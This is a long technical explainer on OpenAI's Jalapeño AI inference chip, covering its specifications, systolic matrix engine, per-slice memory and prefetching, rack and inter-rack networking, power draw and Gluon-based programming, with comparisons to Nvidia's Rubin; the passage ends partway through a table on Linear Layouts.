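Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out the most obvious drawback, which is that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others to train its models. Ho replied that the company needs a lot of computing power and that Jalapeño is only one source of it. Moving requests to Jalapeño can also free GPUs for training.

A less obvious drawback of an inference-only chip is that it has fewer uses when demand drops. An operator with GPUs can serve users during the day and train models at night, as Deutscher (2026) implies in *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* by noting that Rubin runs both workloads. Jalapeños can process batches of requests that aren't urgent, and they could take over part of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. In this stage, a model writes many answers, a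 program scores them, and the training system adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the answers is ordinary inference, so Jalapeños could do that part while GPUs calculate the updates.

Ho told Axios in June that OpenAI was considering training as a use for later chips, and said, "we will try to maximize our architecture in different dimensions". A training version would be more than a small revision because it would need more memory per model and a different network.

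A change in model design could be a bigger problem, since OpenAI will be using these chips for years. Cerebras and Groq, founded about a decade ago, ran into a similar problem. They filled their chips with SRAM, a very fast memory on the die, to avoid the slower memory outside it. Language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and both companies had to add external memory, as Ma and Patterson recount. Jalapeño is less exposed to this risk because it uses HBM and its network can spread one model over many chips.

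Diffusion models could reduce Jalapeño's advantage. They produce many tokens at once and refine them over several rounds, instead of writing one token at a time. Ma and Patterson expect this to increase only the demand for computing speed, so Jalapeño's extra bandwidth would matter less and a chip like Rubin would become more competitive. Jalapeño would still be useful, as it has about three quarters of the peak speed of a Rubin die. Buying a single kind of chip would also still make sense, because *Sangam* (2026), which studies how to serve diffusion language models, found that no fixed split between prefill and decode machines was best for both phases.

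OpenAI also has an advantage over companies that sell chips to others, because it knows years ahead which model designs its researchers are exploring and decides which chips run each model. If a new design doesn't suit Jalapeño well, OpenAI can run it on GPUs and use Jalapeño for the models it already serves.

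## How does the chip work inside?

More memory bandwidth helps only if the data reach the arithmetic units on time, so OpenAI's engineers designed Jalapeño largely to reduce delays in getting data to them. They divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own share of the memory, and linked the slices with two separate networks.

Most public details come from journalists who heard the engineers' August talk and analysts who visited the lab, because the talk's slides and video won't be free to everyone until mid-December (Hot Chips, 2026).

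### Specifications

| Feature | Figure | Source | Stepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, MXFP4 | 13.4 petaflops | ServeTheHome | B0, according to Shan and colleagues |
| Peak speed, MXFP8 | 3.4 petaflops | Tom's Hardware | Not stated |
| Memory | 216 GiB of HBM4 | ServeTheHome | Not stated |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 terabytes per second | ServeTheHome | Not stated |
| Clock speed | 1.70 GHz in the lab, 1.80 GHz planned | Tom's Hardware | A0 for the lab figure |
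| Power rating | 700 watts | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Sustained power in tests | 550 watts or less | OpenAI | A0 |
| Core slices | 64 | Tom's Hardware | Not stated |
| Silicon | One reticle-sized compute die, one I/O die | Shan and colleagues | Not stated |

The A0 labels follow from the dates, because B0 was still at the factory in August.

It is unclear whether the 13.4 petaflops figure assumes a clock speed of 1.70 or 1.80 GHz. If it assumes 1.80 GHz, A0 peaks at about 12.7 petaflops in the lab. If it assumes 1.70 GHz, the faster clock would raise the peak to about 14.2. OpenAI said in June that its samples were already running at the production frequency, so it has apparently raised its target since then. The faster clock adds only 6%, and chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster, which uses more power. Most of B0's expected 25% gain in work per watt must therefore come from other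 changes, which OpenAI has not described in detail.

The chip computes in MXFP8, the eight-bit relative of MXFP4, at a quarter of its MXFP4 speed. The most common version of MXFP8 has four significant bits, twice as many as MXFP4, so a multiplier needs roughly four times the area, which would explain the difference in speed. The lower speed matters because developers often keep the parts of a model that are more sensitive to precision, such as attention, in eight bits or more.

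The memory capacity matches the six stacks visible in the June photograph. SemiAnalysis describes an HBM4 stack that Samsung showed at a chip-design conference in 2026, with a capacity of 36 gigabytes and 2,048 data pins. Six of these hold 216 gigabytes. (Memory makers count in binary units, so the precise term is gibibytes, or GiB, which are about 7% larger than decimal gigabytes.) To reach 15.4 terabytes per second, each pin has to carry 10 gigabits per second:

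6 stacks × 2,048 pins × 10 gigabits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 15,360 gigabytes per second

That is about 2.6 terabytes per second for each stack. Samsung's reached 3.3, so Jalapeño's speed is well within what HBM4 has achieved.

The I/O die contains the circuits that send data out of the package, to other Jalapeños and to an ordinary processor that manages the chip. Putting them on a separate die leaves more room for arithmetic on the compute die, which is already close to the reticle limit. A die that size is likely to have a defect, but Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI can still use a chip with a faulty core or memory channel, presumably by switching off the faulty part.

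### Multiplying matrices

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Jalapeño does it with a weight-stationary systolic array, a grid of small multipliers in which the weights stay in place while the numbers representing the tokens move past them. Shan and colleagues compare it to the arrays in Google's TPUs. The semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights (2026) describes the array the same way, based on OpenAI's patents.

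Suppose token A is (1, 2) and token B is (3, 4). The weight matrix has 5 and 6 in its top row and 7 and 8 in its bottom row. The result for A should be (19, 22), because 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 and 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. For B it should be (43, 50).

The array first loads one weight into each of its four cells, in the same arrangement as in the matrix. Each token's first number then enters the top row from the left, and its second number enters the bottom row one step later. At each step, a cell multiplies the number arriving from the left by its weight and adds any sum arriving from above. It then passes the original number to the right and the new sum down, and the finished sums leave from the bottom row.

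| Step | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The array loaded each weight once and used it for both tokens, and no cell wrote an unfinished sum back to memory. This saves power, because moving a number often takes more energy than multiplying it. The cells were idle half the time only because the example is so short. With a thousand tokens, the array would take 1,002 steps, and each cell would be busy for 1,000 of them.

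Real arrays are much larger, and they waste work when a matrix doesn't fill the grid. Caballo Compute's *designing AI chip hardware and software*, a set of notes on chip designer Bjarke Roune's ideas, gives the example of an attention calculation that is 64 numbers wide. It fits a 64-by-64 array exactly, but on a 256-by-256 array, 75% of the cells do no useful work. GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model and one of the three in the August tests, has attention heads of this width. It represents each token with 2,880 numbers, which fill exactly 45 blocks of 64 but need 12 blocks of 256, with the last only a quarter full.

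A larger array also takes longer to deliver its results. A token's last result leaves an n-by-n array after 2n − 1 steps, or three steps in the example above. At 1.7 GHz, this takes 0.30 microseconds for a 256-wide array and 0.07 for a 64-wide one. The delay hardly matters in prefill, when thousands of tokens follow each other through the array. In decode, it recurs whenever one multiplication has to wait for another's result.

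However, a 64-wide array does only a quarter as much arithmetic per incoming number as a 256-wide one, so nearby memory has to supply numbers four times as fast to reach the same computing speed. The chip also has to schedule many more blocks.

Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño supports smaller shapes than TPUs do, so its speed doesn't drop suddenly when a matrix has an awkward size. They also say that Amazon's Trainium and the startup Etched's chips have very large arrays, which can need large batches or exactly divisible dimensions to run efficiently. OpenAI hasn't published the size of Jalapeño's arrays, so it's hard to tell how big the benefit is. At 1.7 GHz, 13.4 petaflops is about 62,000 multiplications per slice per clock cycle, as many as a single array of about 250 by 250 could do. Since Jalapeño supports smaller shapes, each slice probably has several smaller arrays, or one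 that it can divide.

### Giving each slice its own memory

On a GPU, every core can read every memory address through a large shared cache. This makes programming easier because the programmer doesn't need to know where the data are. An engineer who writes as zartbot explains the drawbacks in *重新设计推理芯片* ("Redesigning the inference chip"), a Chinese analysis of Jalapeño. Nvidia had to split the shared cache into partitions to supply so many cores. Crossing between partitions adds about 200 clock cycles on Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and almost 400 on Blackwell. Requests that need the same path must also queue. zartbot expects Rubin to achieve only 60 to 70% of its memory bandwidth in practice, but this is a personal estimate by a longtime critic of Nvidia's design.

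Jalapeño has no shared cache of this kind, according to zartbot. Each of its 64 core slices has a short, direct path to its own portion of HBM. If OpenAI divided everything evenly, each core slice has about 3.4 GiB of memory, 240 gigabytes per second of bandwidth and 210 teraflops of computing speed. Besides the matrix engine, each core slice has a vector unit for operations on lists of 32-bit numbers and a scalar unit for single values such as memory addresses.

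Two networks connect the slices. A collective network handles common exchanges that involve many cores at once, such as adding up partial results. A general on-chip network carries everything else, including traffic to and from other chips.

OpenAI hasn't published exactly how it distributes a model across the slices. For a model with ordinary attention, one layer of a decode step could work like this:

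1. The collective network gives each slice a copy of the token's current numbers.
2. Each slice reads its share of the attention weights from its own memory. It calculates a query, a key and a value for the attention heads assigned to it, and adds the key and value to its part of the KV cache.
3. The slice reads the older keys and values for the same heads. It compares the query with the keys, and the vector unit turns the scores into proportions for mixing the values. No data have to leave the slice during this step.
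4. The slice multiplies the result by its share of the next weight matrix. This gives only part of each sum, so the slices combine their parts over the collective network.
5. If the model is a mixture of experts, a small calculation selects the experts for this token. The general network carries the token's numbers to the slices or chips that hold those experts' weights, and brings the results back.
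6. The slices combine the experts' results and start on the next layer.

These exchanges involve little data. DeepSeek R1 represents a token with 7,168 16-bit numbers, or about 14 kilobytes, while the chips read roughly 300 megabytes of four-bit weights per layer. Delay is the bigger problem. The model has 61 layers, so at its fastest speed of 1.43 milliseconds per token, the chips have about 23 microseconds for each layer. Each microsecond of waiting per layer adds about 4% to the total time.

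This arrangement works only if the software puts the data in the right place. A slice that needs data from another slice's memory has to wait for a network to deliver it. The work also has to be spread evenly, because if one slice reads twice as much as the others, the others have to wait for it. Language models suit the design fairly well because they use the same weights in the same order for every token. Shan and colleagues add that careful placement limits communication between slices to a few known patterns, which the chip can carry out while it calculates. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to balance because the choice of experts changes from token to token.

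### Cache instead of a scratchpad

Within a slice, data must still move from HBM to the arithmetic units. Most other accelerators move it through a scratchpad, a small, fast memory managed by the program. The program uses a copying engine to fetch a block of data from HBM, waits at a barrier until the whole block has arrived, and then starts calculating. The programmer knows what is in the scratchpad at any time, so performance is fairly predictable. But setting up the copy and waiting at the barrier take about as long for a small block as for a large one. Programs usually hide this delay by working on large blocks and fetching the next one while they process the current one. When a decode step has only a few tokens to process, there may not be enough work to hide it.

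Jalapeño's cores are more like those of an ordinary computer processor. They have a cache, a fast memory in which the hardware automatically keeps recently fetched data. They also work out of order, so a core can carry out a later instruction whose data are ready while an earlier one waits. Each calculation can start as soon as its own data arrive, without waiting for a whole block. Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, credits this with cutting the fixed delays that push other designs towards large batches.

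The drawback is that a core can look only a limited distance ahead, and HBM is slow to respond. To keep the memory busy, a slice must have enough reads in progress to cover the response time:

data in transit = bandwidth × response time

If a read takes 400 nanoseconds, a slice needs 96 kilobytes in transit at all times to use its full bandwidth of 240 gigabytes per second. That is 1,500 reads of 64 bytes each. Even large out-of-order processors can usually track only a fraction of that many instructions, so the core relies on prefetching, or requesting data well before an instruction needs it.

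Prefetching is hard to time. The core stalls if the data arrive late, but data that arrive too early may push out something the core still needs, or be pushed out of the cache themselves before the core uses them. Shan and colleagues consider prefetching less predictable than copying data into a scratchpad, as does TechInsights. To address this, OpenAI has Codex, its programming agent, search for a good prefetching pattern for each matrix shape. The search depends on tracing, a detailed record of what the chip is doing at each moment. Shan and colleagues say tracing was limited on A0 and is much better on B0, which should make B0 easier to tune.

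Weights are the easiest data to prefetch, because the chip reads them in the same order for every token. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because their experts are selected only as each token is processed. All three models in the August tests use this design, so their speeds suggest that OpenAI has found a workable way to handle it, at least for short tests with a fixed request size.

### The bandwidth ceiling

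At Hot Chips, OpenAI used a simple calculation to show that memory bandwidth alone doesn't determine how fast a model can answer. It assumes that arithmetic and communication take no time at all:

highest speed for one user = N × B ÷ K

The maximum number of tokens per second for each user is the chips' combined memory bandwidth divided by the amount of data the model reads per token. Each Jalapeño can read 15.4 terabytes per second, so a rack of 128 can read about 1,971 terabytes per second. If the model reads one terabyte per token, the maximum is about 1,971 tokens per second for each user. If it reads two terabytes, the maximum is about 986.

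This matches the range of 1,000 to 2,000 on OpenAI's slide, as ServeTheHome reports it. A model that used a trillion weights for each token, stored in 8 to 16 bits each, would read one to two terabytes per token. At four bits, it would read half a terabyte, and the ceiling would be about 3,900. OpenAI put the ceiling with speculative decoding at 5,000 to 10,000, which implies about five tokens per pass through the large model.

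OpenAI's engineers acknowledged that the real system is well below these speeds. Much of the gap comes from delays that don't shrink when memory gets faster. A more realistic formula adds a wait of d for each of the model's L layers:

time per token = K ÷ (N × B) + L × d

The table applies it to a model with 60 layers that reads one terabyte per token. The waits are invented for illustration.

| Case | Reading | Waiting | Tokens per second |
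|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 0.51 ms | none | 1,970 |
| 10 microseconds per layer | 0.51 ms | 0.60 ms | 900 |
| Same wait, twice the bandwidth | 0.25 ms | 0.60 ms | 1,170 |
| Half the wait, original bandwidth | 0.51 ms | 0.30 ms | 1,240 |

In this example, halving the wait helps slightly more than doubling the bandwidth. Adding chips has the same limitation as adding bandwidth, and it can lengthen the waits because more chips have to exchange results.

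OpenAI blamed these waits on several features of existing hardware. One is contention in a shared memory system. Another is the global memory fence, an instruction that makes all cores wait until their earlier reads and writes are complete. Zartbot explains that GPU cores run independently, so the hardware can't predict when each will reach the fence and has to check all of them. Cores also have to take turns when they send data to other chips through shared equipment.

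GPUs normally hide such delays by switching to other work, but a small batch doesn't provide enough of it. Neither the memory nor the arithmetic units then run at full capacity, because everything is waiting for something else. The roofline model doesn't cover this case. zartbot says most serving software reaches only 100 to 200 tokens per second per user on Nvidia's B300-class hardware, about a tenth of OpenAI's ceiling. That comparison is rough, because the ceiling assumes 128 Jalapeños and a model that reads all its weights for every token.

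The same problem affects comparisons with Jalapeño's own results. Its 694 tokens per second on Kimi K2.5 looks closer to the ceiling than it is, because Kimi has a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Those take up 16 to 32 gigabytes, depending on how many are in four bits and how many in eight. At 694 tokens per second, the chips were reading 11 to 22 terabytes of weights per second, which isn't much more than the bandwidth of a single Jalapeño.

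Shan and colleagues mention setups that split a model across 8 or 32 chips, but not which one produced this result. Kimi would have used 9 to 18% of the available bandwidth with 8 chips, or less than 5% with 32. In June, Richard Ho expected Jalapeño to run OpenAI's most important workloads "close to the hardware’s theoretical limits". At its fastest setting, the chip was much faster than the Nvidia system in the test but still far from its memory limit. This setting is the hardest case because it spreads very little work over several chips, and larger batches use the hardware better. The software was also only a few months old, so there is probably room for improvement.

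### How do the specifications compare with Rubin's?

Rubin is a fairer comparison than Blackwell because, like Jalapeño, it uses HBM4. A Rubin package has two compute dies, so each Rubin figure in the table is for half a package.

| | Jalapeño | Rubin, per compute die |
|---|---|---|
| Peak four-bit speed | 13.4 petaflops (MXFP4) | 17.5 petaflops (NVFP4) |
| HBM4 stacks | 6 | 4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 15.4 terabytes per second | 9.8 to 11 terabytes per second |
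| Power rating | 700 watts | 900 to 1,150 watts |
| Peak speed per kilowatt | 19 petaflops | 15 to 19 petaflops |
| Bandwidth per kilowatt | 22 terabytes per second | 9 to 12 terabytes per second |

Rubin's bandwidth is a range because the sources disagree. Shan and colleagues give 9.6 gigabits per second for each memory pin, or 19.7 terabytes per second for the package. zartbot gives 22 terabytes per second for the package, which would require 10.7 gigabits per second per pin. At that speed, Rubin's pins would be slightly faster than Jalapeño's, whereas Shan and colleagues conclude that they are slightly slower. Jalapeño has at least 40% more bandwidth per compute die either way.

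The two peak speeds are for four-bit formats with different shared scales. MXFP4 uses one scale for every 32 values and limits it to powers of two, while Nvidia's NVFP4 uses one for every 16 and allows finer steps. NVFP4 therefore usually preserves a model's accuracy better, but takes up 4.5 bits per value instead of 4.25. A petaflop is about the same amount of arithmetic in both formats. But if part of a model works well in NVFP4 and needs eight bits on Jalapeño, Jalapeño runs that part at a quarter of its peak speed.

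Figures per kilowatt are the most useful for a company limited by electricity. Jalapeño's peak arithmetic speed per kilowatt is about the same as Rubin's at the 900-watt setting, assuming Rubin can reach its full speed at that power, and about 25% higher than Rubin's at the 1,150-watt setting. Its memory bandwidth per kilowatt is roughly twice Rubin's, which should help most in decode. The higher bandwidth comes mainly from using more memory. OpenAI has to buy 8.6 stacks of HBM4 for each kilowatt of rated power, compared with 3.5 to 4.4 for Rubin.

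## How are the chips joined into racks and larger systems?

OpenAI mounts 128 Jalapeños in a rack and can link 16 racks into one system of 2,048 chips. Each chip can send data three times as fast within its own rack as to other racks, which affects how software can divide a model among chips. OpenAI described the overall layout at Hot Chips. Most details about trays, cables and power come from Shan and colleagues, who label a few as their own inferences.

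### A pair of racks

The basic unit is a pair of racks side by side. One contains 16 accelerator trays with eight Jalapeños each, plus eight trays of network switches. The other contains 16 host trays, each with two AMD EPYC server processors and 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. OpenAI named the trays after curry dishes, calling the accelerator trays Vindaloo, the switch trays Chana and the host trays Katsu.

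Each host manages one accelerator tray. Eight PCIe cables, enough for one per chip, connect the two across the front of the racks. PCIe is the standard link between a computer's main processor and its add-on cards.

Each host also has a connection of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second to the rest of the data center. The eight Jalapeños it manages can together send 6,400 gigabytes per second over their own networks, 128 times as much. The host's connection can be slower because prompts and answers are small, and a model's much larger intermediate results travel between accelerators without passing through a host.

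### The network inside a rack

Every Jalapeño has 32 network lanes, each carrying 200 gigabits per second in each direction. Twenty-four of them connect to the local network, which links the 128 chips in the rack. Those 24 lanes together carry 4.8 terabits, or 600 gigabytes, per second in each direction.

Six of the switch trays serve the local network. Each contains one Tomahawk 6, a Broadcom switch chip with a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second. That is exactly enough:

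128 chips × 4.8 terabits per second = 614.4 terabits per second

6 switches × 102.4 terabits per second = 614.4 terabits per second

The lane count also matches if each chip runs four lanes to each of the six switches, since every switch then needs 512 lanes and a Tomahawk 6 has 512. Any chip can then reach any other in the rack through a single switch, and all of them can send at full speed at once if the traffic is spread evenly. There are no spare lanes, though, so if a switch fails, every chip loses a sixth of its local bandwidth.

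OpenAI could have connected more chips by giving each one less bandwidth. An analyst quoted by Broadcom (2026) points out that one Tomahawk 6 can link 512 accelerators directly, with one lane each. Six switches used this way would give each of 512 chips 150 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Those chips would also fill four racks, which would probably be too far apart for the copper cables OpenAI uses within a rack.

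The cables form a backplane, a fixed bundle at the back of the rack that the trays plug into, as in Nvidia's systems. A lane needs one pair of wires for each direction, so each rack has 8,192 pairs, with 6,144 in the local network and 2,048 in the global network. Passive copper needs no lasers or amplifiers, but at these speeds the signal becomes too weak after a metre or two. Broadcom advertises the Tomahawk 6 as having the longest reach over passive copper, according to insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025).

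### The network between racks

The remaining eight lanes on each chip connect to the global network, which links all 16 racks. Together, these lanes carry 1.6 terabits, or 200 gigabytes, per second in each direction. OpenAI treats the 2,048 chips as one scale-up domain, a group of accelerators with a network fast enough to serve one model together. In its August results, OpenAI argued that a large domain reduces data movement because the whole workload can stay within one connected system.

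Data going to another rack first crosses the copper backplane to one of two global switch trays. Optical modules called transceivers, plugged into the front of the tray, convert the electrical signals to light and send them over fibre. Equipment in the destination rack reverses these steps.

Shan and colleagues think each global tray contains two Tomahawk 6 chips, and the bandwidth figures support this. A rack's 128 Jalapeño chips can send 204.8 terabits per second to the global switches. Forwarding that traffic through the optics takes another 204.8, so the rack needs 409.6 terabits per second of switching capacity, or four Tomahawk 6 chips. It also needs 128 transceivers of 1.6 terabits per second, one for each Jalapeño. That is 32 per Tomahawk 6, half of the 64 ports of that speed that ServeTheHome's *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Launched for 1.6TbE Generation* lists for the chip. The other half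 of its capacity would serve the backplane.

Shan and colleagues also infer that the light passes through optical circuit switches in every rack. An ordinary switch reads the address on each packet of data and sends the packet there. An optical circuit switch connects one fibre to another, often with tiny mirrors, and keeps them connected until someone changes the setting. It adds very little delay and uses little power, but it can't route packets individually. Operators could use it to bypass a broken rack or regroup racks for a different model. ServeTheHome's account of OpenAI's slides mentions only the Tomahawk switches, so the optical switches remain unconfirmed.

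According to Shan and colleagues, the global network is "rail-only" and has eight rails, meaning that it directly links each chip only to others on the same rail. The rails probably correspond to the eight positions in a tray, with the first chip in every tray on one rail, the second on another, and so on. Each rail would then connect 256 chips, 16 from each rack. To reach a chip on a different rail in another rack, data would also have to cross a local network at one end. This makes the route slightly longer, but OpenAI doesn't have to buy another layer of switches to join the rails.

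If this reading is right, a chip can't always use its full 200 gigabytes per second between racks. Each rack would have 16 transceivers per rail and 15 other racks to reach, or about one transceiver per rail for each of the other racks. Traffic spread over all the racks could use nearly all the bandwidth. But if all 128 chips in a rack sent data to the same other rack, they would share eight transceivers, and each chip would get only about 12.5 gigabytes per second. The system could send some of the data through other racks, or the optical switches could give that pair of racks more links.

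OpenAI calls the layout a "half-flattened" two-level Clos network. In an ordinary two-level Clos network, accelerators connect to a lower layer of switches, and an upper layer connects those switches to each other. One way to flatten the network would be to replace the upper layer with optical circuit switches, but OpenAI's phrase could also describe other designs.

OpenAI confirmed after its talk that both networks use Ethernet, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia uses its own NVLink inside a rack and Ethernet or InfiniBand between racks. Broadcom, which sells the switches, argues that using Ethernet for both networks lets operators manage everything with the same tools. OpenAI has joined an industry group that is developing Ethernet standards for scale-up networks, Converge Digest reports. The group's other members include Broadcom, AMD and Nvidia.

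The difference in size between OpenAI's 2,048-chip domain and the 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack is partly a matter of terminology. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the bandwidth between Rubin racks as 1.6 terabits per second per GPU, the same as on Jalapeño's global network. Nvidia calls this network between racks "scale-out" and doesn't include it in the scale-up domain. Nvidia's GPUs also reach that network through separate adapters, while Jalapeño's I/O die connects directly to both of its networks. The direct connection could reduce delays, and OpenAI says it prioritized low latency on both networks, but its Hot Chips specifications list only their bandwidth.

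Later generations may use different links. Richard Ho told an industry forum that electrical signals are reaching their limits in distance and quality as speeds rise, so optics will play a larger part, especially beyond the rack. Converge Digest reports that he expects a gradual move from pluggable transceivers to optics mounted near the processor and eventually in the same package. Optics in the package could save the most power and space, but they are harder to service than pluggable modules, which a technician can replace.

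### Splitting a model across the chips

OpenAI intends the faster local network for tensor parallelism and the slower global one for expert parallelism.

Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among several chips. The earlier systolic-array example multiplied the token (1, 2) by a matrix with 5 and 6 in its top row and 7 and 8 in its bottom row. Suppose one chip stores the top row and another stores the bottom. The first calculates 1 × 5 and 1 × 6 to get (5, 6), and the second calculates 2 × 7 and 2 × 8 to get (14, 16). The chips then add these partial results to get (19, 22), and both usually need the sum before they can continue. Each chip reads only half of the weights, so the answer arrives sooner, but the chips have to communicate at every layer.

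Expert parallelism, which applies to mixture-of-experts models, keeps each expert whole and puts different experts on different chips. Suppose four chips hold one expert each, and the model selects experts 2 and 4 for a token. The chip handling that token sends its numbers to chips 2 and 4, which run their experts and return the results. Chips 1 and 3 can work on other tokens in the meantime.

With many chips, expert parallelism needs much less bandwidth. One example is DeepSeek R1 processing a batch of 8,192 tokens, each represented by about 14 kilobytes of data, with one layer's 256 experts divided among 256 chips.

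In tensor parallelism, every chip computes a partial result for every token in the batch. To add up these results with a common method, each chip sends nearly twice the batch's 117 megabytes, and adding more chips doesn't reduce this amount. In expert parallelism, each chip handles only 32 tokens. It sends each token to eight experts and returns results for the tokens that reach its own expert.

| Method | Sent by each chip per layer | Time at 600 GB/s | Time at 200 GB/s |
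|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 234 megabytes | 0.39 ms | 1.17 ms |
| Expert parallelism | 7.3 megabytes | 0.01 ms | 0.04 ms |

These times cover only the experts' part of the layer and assume that the tokens spread evenly. Since 256 chips fill two racks, some of the traffic would have to use the global network. Expert parallelism would still be about 10 times as fast as tensor parallelism if it ran entirely at 200 gigabytes per second and tensor parallelism ran at 600. Operators can combine the two methods by splitting attention over a few chips in one rack and spreading the experts over several racks.

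When the system generates an answer for a single user, latency between chips matters more than bandwidth, as it does between the slices of one chip. Even at 200 gigabytes per second, sending one token's partial results takes less than 0.2 microseconds.

### What 2,048 chips add up to

| | One rack | 16 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeños | 128 | 2,048 |
| Network bandwidth per chip | 600 gigabytes per second | 200 gigabytes per second |
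| Peak speed, MXFP4 | 1.7 exaflops | 27 exaflops |
| HBM4 | 27 TiB | 432 TiB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 petabytes per second | 32 petabytes per second |

OpenAI's totals for the large system are the single-chip figures multiplied by 2,048. At 13.4 petaflops and 216 GiB per chip, that comes to 27.4 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops) and 432 TiB. These totals don't measure how well so many chips work together. The benchmark runs that Shan and colleagues describe split a model across 8 chips (one tray) and later across 32 (a quarter of a rack). Neither arrangement needs the global network, so there is little public evidence of how well that network performs.

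A single rack has almost 30 terabytes of memory, enough to store the weights of a model with 20 trillion parameters, which would take up about 10 terabytes at four bits per parameter. Joining 16 racks is more useful for collecting enough tokens for each expert and for storing the KV caches of many long conversations. Shan and colleagues estimate that scale-up networking accounts for only about 10% of the system's cost, which they consider good value if OpenAI later serves models with 10 to 20 trillion parameters or contexts of two to four million tokens.

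### How much power does a rack use?

Shan and colleagues put the accelerator rack at 130 kilowatts. The host rack draws about 31 kilowatts in production, but operators provision roughly 50 kilowatts for it.

| Part | Power | Per Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| 128 chips at their 700-watt rating | 90 kilowatts | 0.70 kilowatts |
| Rest of the accelerator rack | 40 kilowatts | 0.32 kilowatts |
| Host rack in production | 31 kilowatts | 0.24 kilowatts |
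| Total | 161 kilowatts | 1.26 kilowatts |

An installed Jalapeño therefore needs about 80% more power than its package rating. The 40 kilowatts for the rest of the accelerator rack presumably cover the switches, transceivers, cooling equipment and power-conversion losses. The hosts use almost a fifth of the total, though they do little of the model's arithmetic.

An operator who reserves the full 50 kilowatts for the hosts has to plan for 180 kilowatts per pair of racks, or 1.41 kilowatts per chip. Actual consumption could be lower than 1.26 kilowatts per chip, because OpenAI measured at most 550 watts per chip in sustained use. If the 130-kilowatt figure assumes 700 watts per chip, then at 550 watts the pair would draw about 142 kilowatts, or 1.11 kilowatts per chip. At 161 kilowatts per pair, the full system of 2,048 chips would need about 2.6 megawatts, before counting the building's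 own cooling and electrical losses.

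## How is it programmed?

Each slice of a Jalapeño works fastest on data in its own memory, so software has to specify where every piece of a model goes. OpenAI's engineers control this placement in Gluon, a language OpenAI first developed for GPUs, and they now leave much of the detailed work to AI models.

### Why new chips struggle with software

A company's first accelerator seldom competes with Nvidia's. Lorica told Richard Ho in September that the first one is usually "a freebie pass". Software is often the reason. Nvidia has spent almost two decades building CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, which includes ready-made code and debugging tools. PyTorch and the other main frameworks for building AI models run on it without changes. Developers who move to another chip have to rewrite much of the underlying code, which can take months, according to Wheatley's *With $23M in funding,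 Luminal is the latest startup to put Nvidia's* (2026).

*Linear Layouts* (Zhou, Lezcano-Casado and colleagues, 2025) points out that Nvidia's libraries are excellent for standard operations, but that a new model often introduces an operation they lack, and developers then have to write a kernel from scratch. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs ran DeepSeek R1 well for years because engineers kept improving the kernels. As of August 2026, nobody had written the tuned kernels Hopper needed for Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*.

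AMD's experience shows how much weak software can hold a chip back. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall giving AMD a 0% chance of catching up with Nvidia in AI accelerators because its software was broken. Six months later they rated its chances much higher. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* reports that in August 2026 Nvidia's systems were still up to five times cheaper per token than AMD's at one speed setting. That test used open-source serving software, and AMD's own software gave different results on parts of the same model.

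OpenAI has an easier task than AMD because it has no outside developers to win over. Jalapeño is for internal use, though OpenAI hasn't ruled out a broader rollout (Roach, 2026, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*). OpenAI's engineers need kernels only for the models they choose to run on it.

### Gluon

Gluon is based on Triton, a Python-like language for writing kernels. In both languages, a programmer writes one program and the hardware runs many copies of it, each on a different tile, or block of data. Triton's compiler decides how to arrange the tiles, allocate memory and move data. This works well for many kernels, but when hand-tuned code is faster, a Triton programmer can do little to match it. Gluon leaves these decisions to the programmer.

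A layout specifies where each number in a tile goes. An example in Triton's *Introduction to Gluon* shows how much layouts matter. A simple kernel copies data on Nvidia's GB200 at 666 gigabytes per second, about 8% of the GPU's peak memory bandwidth, because each instance of the program moves only one number at a time. To move many at once, the programmer has to choose a layout.

On a GPU, each copy of a Gluon program is a thread block, a group of threads that work together, and the hardware assigns it to a core with room. ServeTheHome reports that on Jalapeño, OpenAI programs each physical core as a thread block. Shan and colleagues add that each program is a persistent thread, which they take to mean that it stays on its core and works through several tiles that the programmer assigns in advance.

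Suppose 64 cores have to process a matrix of 256 tiles. The programmer could assign tiles 5, 69, 133 and 197 to core 5, and four tiles in the same pattern to every other core. The software can then store those four tiles in core 5's memory and request each one before the core needs it. If the hardware chose the core at the last moment, the software couldn't place the data in advance.

But the programmer also has to balance the work. With 100 tiles, 36 cores get two each and 28 get only one. Those 28 cores are idle during the second round, which wastes about 22% of the available computing time. A different tile size might avoid this, but could be a worse fit for the matrix engine. Every matrix shape involves choices like these, and some of Jalapeño's kernels are about 3,000 lines long.

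### Linear Layouts

Gluon describes layouts with Linear Layouts, a system developed mostly by OpenAI engineers. Zhou and colleagues define a linear layout as a linear map between vector spaces over F₂, the number system that contains only 0 and 1. The software writes a storage location in binary, and each digit that is 1 contributes a fixed shift in row or column.

Suppose four cores store a matrix with four rows and four columns. Each core has four storage slots, and all numbering starts at 0. One possible layout is:

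| Binary digit that is 1 | Shift in row | Shift in column |
|---|---|---|
| Slot number, digit worth 1 | 0 | 1 |
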